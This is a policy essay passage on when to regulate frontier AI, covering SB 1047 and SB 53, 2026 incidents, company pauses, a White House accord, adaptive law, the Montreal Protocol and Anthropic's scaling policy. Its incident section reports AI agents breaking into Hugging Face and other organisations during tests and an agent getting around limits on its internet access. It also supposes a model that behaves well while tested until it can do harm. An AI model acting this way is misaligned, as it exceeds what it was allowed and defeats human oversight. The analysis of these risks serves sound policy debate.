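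Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He agreed with its sponsor that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". But he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. He feared it would give the public a false sense of security. He also wanted rules based on better evidence, and asked a group of academics to advise on them.

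In June 2025 the group recommended more transparency, whistleblower protection and an incident reporting system. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. Large developers must now publish how they manage catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. They do not have to hire auditors, and the law does not generally ban releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

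The veto led to a weaker law as well as a later one. SB 1047's main duties would have begun in January 2025, and SB 53's began in January 2026. People who think SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases was unworkable may consider the delay worthwhile, because the advisers' report helped produce a law that the governor would sign and companies could follow. For those who think the ban was the bill's most valuable part, the loss is greater than a year's delay, because California still has no such ban.

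The superforecasters' estimate of AI catastrophe by 2030 allows a rough comparison of the losses from delay and from a weaker law. It implies a yearly risk of about 1 in 4,500 of losing 800 million people. At $10 million a life, a law that removed 1 percent of that risk would prevent about $18 billion of expected harm a year. If SB 1047 would have done that and SB 53 does half as much, then $18 billion of harm went unprevented in the year without either law, and another $9 billion goes unprevented every year after, before subtracting the extra costs of the stricter law. The true figure for 2025 was probably much smaller, since that year's models could do less than those expected by 2030. But the example shows that a permanent difference in strictness soon matters more than a single year's delay.

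The year of study did not resolve Newsom's main objection either, which was that SB 1047 singled out the largest developers. SB 53 also does this, because it uses the same computing threshold and adds a test of company revenue. The focus on large developers is easier to defend in a law with lighter requirements, since exempting a small company from a reporting duty matters less than exempting it from a safety requirement. Still, legislators who postpone a bill to learn more should say what they hope to learn and check afterwards whether they learned it.

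### The 2026 incidents

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably done it during a test of their hacking abilities. METR investigated and reported on 26 August that about 700 agents had taken part.

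Ten days after OpenAI's discovery, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, some of them as far back as April. The public learned of these intrusions up to about three months after they happened.

Defenders of reactive law hope for events like these. The damage was limited, courts and legislatures were unharmed, and AI systems did things that nobody authorised, a fault like the one people fear in a catastrophe. If governments can learn from small accidents in time, they had a good chance to do so here.

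The attack came three weeks before the European Commission's enforcement powers under the AI Act began. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes a trade group for small technology firms, which called the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence" and said Europe had responded with silence. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, six weeks after the attack. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) describes the requests as mainly a check on whether companies had prepared for the Act, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risks. The AI Office could send the requests so soon because legislators had given it the power two years earlier.

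In the United States, Senator Josh Hawley began investigating OpenAI in early September. By November, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, senior House Democrats had asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. The companies are not legally required to comply.

Existing law does not clearly cover a company whose AI agents break into computers unexpectedly. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without authorisation, and the company can argue that it had no such intent. California's SB 53 requires a report when a developer loses control of a model and someone is killed or injured, but that requirement may not cover an intrusion that hurts nobody. Victims could still sue for negligence, as Dickinson would recommend. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, has drafted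 a bill that would make developers liable when an AI system causes harm by doing something that would be illegal for a person.

By early December, Congress had three substantial bills on frontier AI to consider. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Trahan's FRONTIER Act would impose no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the regulator limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities.

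The incidents helped turn general worry into detailed proposals within five months, which is quick for Congress. But most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it became law, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could, however, issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. If the president signed the bill on 1 February 2027, most of its duties would begin in August 2028, just over two years, or another six doublings at the recent rate, after the attack on Hugging Face.

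Even that date is optimistic. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts them at 56 of the 100 seats in the next Senate, where most bills need 60 votes. President Trump, who has opposed binding rules on AI safety, can also veto whatever passes. According to National Law Review, many of the proposals may not become law before the 2028 elections. In the meantime, it expects state laws, including those of California, New York and Illinois, to set the minimum that companies must meet.

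The American response therefore suggests, as a rough estimate, that a full federal regime would take at least two years even in favourable conditions, when the warning is clear and does little harm. Congress could still act in time if a catastrophe came five years after its first warning, but if it came after one year, only emergency powers or laws already in force would help.

### Pauses by companies

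OpenAI and Anthropic reacted much faster than the law did. On 18 August, four weeks after tracing the Hugging Face attack to its agents, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

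OpenAI's next pause was even quicker. On 20 September, one of its agents got around limits on its internet access during training. The company stopped that training run, and within five days it said it would pause other training and testing in which its most capable models could use outside tools. It then shelved the planned October release of a new model that had not reliably stayed within its instructions in internal tests.

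SB 53 took about a year to go from a proposal to a legal duty, and even the EU's nudification ban didn't apply until almost seven months after negotiators had agreed on it. A company can act in days because it owns the computers, can read its own records of what went wrong, and doesn't need a vote. Legislatures will never be that fast, so a law meant to stop a fast-moving danger has to work through people who can act immediately, whether company staff or officials with emergency powers.

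A voluntary pause has weaknesses. The company decides when it has done enough, and it loses money and ground to its rivals every week it waits. OpenAI's summer pause was over by the end of August, and the September incident came about three weeks later. A pause also depends on someone noticing the problem, and some of the intrusions Anthropic reported in July had happened months earlier. The two companies deserve credit for stopping work they could legally have continued, but their restraint shows only what they were willing to do when the harm was small and the pauses were short.

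### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an agreement on the safety of very advanced AI. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) names the executives as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), the agreement covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

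The accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding, according to the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026). A company that broke the accord would face bad publicity and perhaps an angry president, but nobody could fine it or take it to court for doing so.

The promises also had no dates at first. On 3 December, about nine weeks after the signing, the companies met members of the administration's AI task force and agreed on deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. The companies are also to announce by then how they will prevent their models from getting into other computer systems in unexpected ways, as happened at Hugging Face. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027,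 and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review whether they are keeping the accord.

If the companies keep to these dates, outside auditors will be at work about three months after the signing, far sooner than under any of the bills in Congress. Marchant claims this advantage for soft law. But he and his colleague found that soft-law programmes for AI work better when they have credible indirect enforcement and people see them as legitimate. He gives the example of stem cell research in an article for the Carnegie Council, where he notes that leading journals refuse to publish scientists who ignore the agreed standards. He also warns that companies are less likely to follow guidelines that hurt their profits.

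The accord's nearest equivalent to those journals is the threat that the new Congress will pass a stricter law, and that threat will weaken if the bills stall. The auditors could also put pressure on companies by publishing their findings, which would let investors, customers and legislators see which companies had kept their word. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants the law to require audits of every frontier developer, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. If she is right, auditors who start this winter will have an easier job than those who start in 2028, whether the audits are required by law or voluntary.

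## Laws passed early and designed to be revised

AI improves so quickly that legislators have to write rules for models nobody has tested yet. They could pass a law now and settle some of its details later, as evidence arrives. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), a paper published by George Washington University, recommends this approach as the default for new technologies, because they keep changing and people know little about them at first. Companies may react to a rule by evading it or campaigning against it, so the paper also recommends that regulators prepare to cope with harm as well as try to prevent it.

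For technologies that could lead to extreme harm or benefit, the paper recommends that regulators first specify the outcome and then use scenario planning to work through how it might come about. This is a sensible start, since officials who fear only "an AI disaster" don't know which warning signs to look for. But scenario planning doesn't establish how likely an outcome is, and officials can't use it to prepare for a disaster that none of them has imagined.

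### Reporting before limits

The least burdensome way to act early is to require information and leave restrictions for later. Winter and Bullock want governments to spend heavily on their ability to regulate AI while placing very few burdens on developers. Recruiting experts, setting up secure ways to share information and drafting flexible powers all take years. A government that begins only when the danger is unmistakable will probably be unable to respond in proportion, and may do too little or panic and do too much.

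The Biden administration proposed a modest rule of this kind, which would have required companies building the most advanced AI to report their safety test results and how they protected their models from theft. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months, and they found no company that objected to the basic idea. The government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. A reporting duty is easier to introduce by executive order than by statute, but it is also easier for the next president to remove.

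Reports also achieve little if nobody has the power to act on them. California's SB 53, for example, requires incident reports but gives officials no general power to halt the model involved. If legislators expect to need limits, they can specify in the original statute what happens after a report of a serious incident.

### Triggers and the power to change them

Skladany, a law professor at Penn State, wants legislators to pass laws now that take effect only when AI reaches a certain milestone, or that tighten gradually as models improve. For example, a law might at first let laboratories connect AI that designs biological agents to robots that make them, then ban this once the AI reached the milestone. Companies would know the rules in advance. Legislators would also have to debate what counts as dangerous before they knew which company the answer would hurt.

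A trigger based on a poor measurement can miss the technology it is meant to cover. California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. The full cost was higher, since that figure leaves out earlier research. Still, the release shows how a powerful model could have fallen outside the law within months of its passage.

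Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models a law covers, because an agency can usually change a definition faster than a legislature can pass a new bill. Earlier drafts of SB 1047 took this approach. Winter and Bullock think the sponsors probably added the fixed cost threshold to reassure small companies that the law would never apply to them. A legislature could offer some of that reassurance by letting the agency move the threshold only within a stated range.

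Delegation has limits, because legislators have to settle some things in the statute itself. The European Commission can update many details of the EU's AI Act, but it cannot change the decision to regulate general-purpose models instead of the companies that make them. As a result, companies are often unsure whether a modified model counts as a new one, which would give them additional duties. An agency may also not use its power, or a court may read that power more narrowly than the agency does.

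### Sunset clauses and legislators' interests

A sunset clause sets a date on which a law ends unless the legislature votes to renew it, as Gersen explains in an article on temporary legislation. This addresses the worry that early laws are hard to repeal, because legislators can let the law expire if the danger turns out to be imaginary.

The drawback of an expiry date is that legislators may also let a law lapse when the danger is real. Since 2007 the US government had run a programme to protect chemical plants from terrorists. Congress let the programme's legal authority expire in July 2023, and inspectors could no longer enforce the security rules, although nobody had shown that the threat had gone away.

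Severity affects whether it is worse to keep an unnecessary law or to let a necessary one lapse. Suppose a law costs $10 billion a year and, if the danger is real, prevents $50 billion of expected harm a year from a possible $100 trillion catastrophe. There is a 25 percent chance that research will show the danger to be imaginary. A permanent law would then stay in force for ten unnecessary years, so the expected waste is $25 billion. With a sunset clause, if the danger is real, there is a 20 percent chance that a deadlocked legislature lets the law lapse for two years. The expected loss from a lapse, after subtracting the saved cost of the law, is $12 billion, so the sunset clause is better. But if the catastrophe would cost $600 trillion, that expected loss rises to $87 billion, and the permanent law is better.

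Scholars also dispute whether sunset clauses make legislators reconsider laws. Rebecca Kysar (2011) argues that the clauses tend not to improve lawmakers' information or flexibility, and that they harm the political process. Fagan and Faure (2011), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, reply that her argument is compelling for tax law but that she applies it too broadly. Their reply matters here because people who benefit from a tax break know it and will lobby for its renewal, while those whom a safety rule saves from a catastrophe do not know who they are. The companies that the rule restricts will be glad when it expires.

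The timing of a law can serve legislators and lobbyists as well as the public. In *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions* (2007), Jacob Gersen and Eric Posner study the rules that restrict when legislatures may act or when laws take effect. They point out that a law's date determines when its costs and benefits arrive, and so which groups and officials gain from it. They argue that timing rules should stop representatives from putting their own interests first and correct faults in how legislatures deliberate.

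The Twenty-seventh Amendment to the US Constitution delays any change in the pay of members of Congress until after the next election, so voters can first remove members who voted themselves too large a raise. A delay can also help legislators avoid accountability. A legislator can vote for a strict AI law that starts in six years, take credit for it at the next election, and leave a successor to deal with companies' objections when the law starts to burden them. The law may never take effect, because the successor can postpone it. Similarly, the sponsor of a law with a trigger can set the threshold so high that nobody expects to reach it. One remedy is to include some duties that begin at once, such as testing for the trigger, so that the legislators who vote for the law also answer for some of the burden it imposes.

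### The Montreal Protocol

The best-known law that governments passed early and then tightened is a treaty to protect the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would rise into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over their Antarctic station in spring had thinned by about a third. They suspected CFCs, but other scientists thought winds or the solar cycle might be responsible.

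Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had settled the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole. Industrial countries agreed to freeze their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut it to 80 percent of those levels from 1993 and 50 percent from 1998. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals had ten more years to comply.

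These cuts would not have stopped chlorine from building up. But the treaty also required its members to reassess the controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that, with advice from panels of experts. Members could then vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covered, provided the countries in favour accounted for at least half of total consumption. Such an adjustment bound every member, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical required an amendment, which applied only to countries that ratified it.

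Research flights over Antarctica in August and September 1987 strongly implicated chlorine from CFCs in ozone loss, and in March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had also declined over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. In June 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol met in London, where they agreed to end the use of CFCs in industrial countries by 2000 and added new chemicals to the treaty. The adjustment for CFCs took effect about eight months after the meeting, while the amendment for the new chemicals took about 25 months. In 1992 the members moved the CFC deadline forward to 1996.

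Countries have since phased out nearly 99 percent of the ozone-depleting substances the treaty controls. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Paul Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world without the controls, in which CFC production kept growing, and found that two-thirds of the ozone would have disappeared by 2065.

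Signing the treaty before the science was settled helped mainly by putting a process for revision in place. When strong evidence arrived within months, governments could respond without negotiating a new treaty. Signing early probably saved less time than people suppose, because the evidence came so soon.

Several conditions made the revisions easier. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont made about a quarter. Substitutes were available for many uses and in development for others, and the large producers could hope to profit from selling them. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries a reason to join. From 1991, a fund paid for much of the switch away from CFCs in developing countries. Scientists could also measure chlorine and ozone independently. In 2018 they detected a rise in emissions of one banned CFC. Other scientists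 traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

Frontier AI meets the first condition, since only a few companies build the most advanced models, but it meets the others much less well. Companies can't sell a safe model that does everything a dangerous one does until someone knows how to build it, and no instrument measures the chance that people will lose control of AI. The damage to the ozone layer was also slow enough that governments could begin with cuts that were too small and correct them within five years.

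### How often planned revision happens

In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for American examples of laws that improve as knowledge grows. They counted a programme as "planned adaptation" only if the government had committed in advance to reconsider a rule and was gathering new evidence for that review. They collected 32 initiatives that were supposed to re-examine existing rules, mostly on health, safety and the environment, and found that only five met both conditions.

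More than half of the 32 failed because the researchers could not confirm that anyone had carried them out or that they changed anything important. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. In a few other cases an agency changed rules without studying their effects, and in several more it studied the effects but did nothing with the results. The highway safety agency, for example, published a series of reports on how its rules had worked, but its staff could not point to a rule they had changed because of them. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, but these could also go unused because the legislature has to pass them.

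Five out of 32 is a rough success rate, because the researchers found the cases by asking around and may have missed some. But they searched among programmes with a reputation for revising rules, so the rate among ordinary rules is probably lower.

The air quality system is the most developed of the five. Since 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency has had to review its health standards for six common pollutants every five years. It has often been late, and began several reviews only after lawsuits. Even so, the reviews have led it to tighten some standards and relax others. For soot and other particles, the agency first limited the total amount in the air. When studies linked disease to the smaller particles, it switched to limiting those below 10 micrometres across and later added a limit for those below 2.5. Congress also paid for a ten-year research programme timed to inform the reviews.

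Air safety rules are revised without a fixed schedule. The National Transportation Safety Board sends a team to every civil aviation accident and also studies near misses. Congress made it independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975, after cargo doors had failed on some DC-10s and critics accused the aviation regulator of resisting the Board's advice. By the time of the study, the Board had issued more than 10,000 recommendations on all forms of transport, and the authorities had adopted over 80 percent of them.

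In all five cases, the people who assess the evidence are somewhat separate from those who decide whether to change the rule. The Montreal Protocol similarly separates its expert panels from the governments that vote. McCray and colleagues also found that planned adaptation came from outside the agencies. Officials have reasons to avoid it, since a rule is harder to enforce if companies think it may soon change, reversals can look weak, and budgets barely cover new rules. Companies may prefer a poor rule to one that changes and upsets their plans. Wansley (2016), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis as a Commitment Device*, likewise blames pressure from regulated firms and the agencies' own incentives for leaving outdated rules in place.

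A legislature that wants its early law revised therefore needs stronger measures than asking an agency to keep it under review, such as setting a review deadline, funding the research, giving the assessment to an independent body and letting citizens sue if the agency misses the deadline. These measures also produce evidence that would not otherwise exist, since few people will pay to study a question that the government has closed.

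### Anthropic's triggers under competition

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried out triggers voluntarily. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards for a model that reached a certain level of ability, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons. The company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time.

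The policy had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, including software that blocks dangerous requests and answers. It acted as a precaution, without being certain that its models had crossed the threshold. It could put these safeguards in place without help from anyone else.

Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic (2026) explains that the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer easily argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments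 and rivals to act, but this mostly did not happen. It also doubted that it could meet the strictest security standards alone.

Its main reason was competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company admits that this had not yet happened. It still promises to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has a significant lead over its competitors. The promise ends when a rival catches up, which is when the pressure to take risks is likely to be strongest.

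Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible sign that it took the danger seriously, and might have led others to act. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises. But they note that a footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without similar ones. The old triggers also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company wouldn't have kept. The new version requires regular public reports on risk, although Anthropic still largely judges its own progress.

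Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision of Anthropic's policy, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that it had been easy to think the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". Anthropic was never bound in that way, because it could always change the policy. It published five versions between February and July 2026.

Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic paused anyway. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, it stopped the general release of new advanced models in November, delayed early training of its next one by six weeks, and adopted a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model to research future ones. The decision was more than a gesture, because the company had just entered the stock market. But Anthropic can end the pause whenever it chooses, as companies could with their pauses that summer.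 In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He now wants legislation to require testing and audits and to limit how fast AI can be used to improve itself.

The episode supports writing triggers into law more than it counts against triggers in general. A statute that applied to every developer in a country would remove the fear of losing to a domestic rival, and a company couldn't rewrite it on its own. As Skladany observes, company pledges carry no penalties and don't cover every laboratory. But a national statute wouldn't remove foreign competition or make tests less ambiguous. If anything, companies would dispute a test result more fiercely when the law attached a costly duty to it.

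### When the first clear signal is the catastrophe

A trigger needs a signal that arrives early enough for safeguards to be put in place. Suppose an agency takes six months to confirm that a model has crossed a threshold, and companies take another six months to comply. If the relevant abilities double every four months, newer models will be three doublings beyond the threshold before the safeguards are in place. The legislature therefore has to set the threshold at least three doublings below the dangerous level, though a lower threshold will also cover more harmless models.

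Some dangers may give no usable warning. An engineered virus might not appear dangerous until it had spread, and an AI system that could recognise a test might behave well until it had the means to do harm. A law triggered by an incident would then take effect too late to prevent most of the damage.

Whether a trigger is good enough depends partly on how likely a warning is. Suppose a $100 trillion catastrophe has a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, and a limit on the technology would halve it. Imposing the limit now would prevent $50 billion of expected harm a year. If a clear warning would come first in only 40 percent of cases, a limit that begins with the warning would prevent at most $20 billion a year. Ignoring the cost of the trigger, the early limit is better if it costs less than $30 billion a year. If a warning were almost certain, there would be little reason to pay for the limit in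 advance.

Legislators can make a warning more likely by using earlier signs, such as near misses instead of accidents, as air safety investigators do. They can also reverse the trigger by imposing a restriction from the start and loosening it when there is evidence of safety. Adaptive speed limits work this way, and so do Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, under which a developer would need a strong argument that a model is safe enough. If no evidence emerges, the limit stays in place and the public isn't left unprotected. But someone has to judge whether the argument is good, and if nobody yet knows how to show that a very capable model is safe, a temporary limit could become a ban that no legislature voted for. A scheduled vote on whether to continue the limit would at least make legislators take responsibility for that decision.
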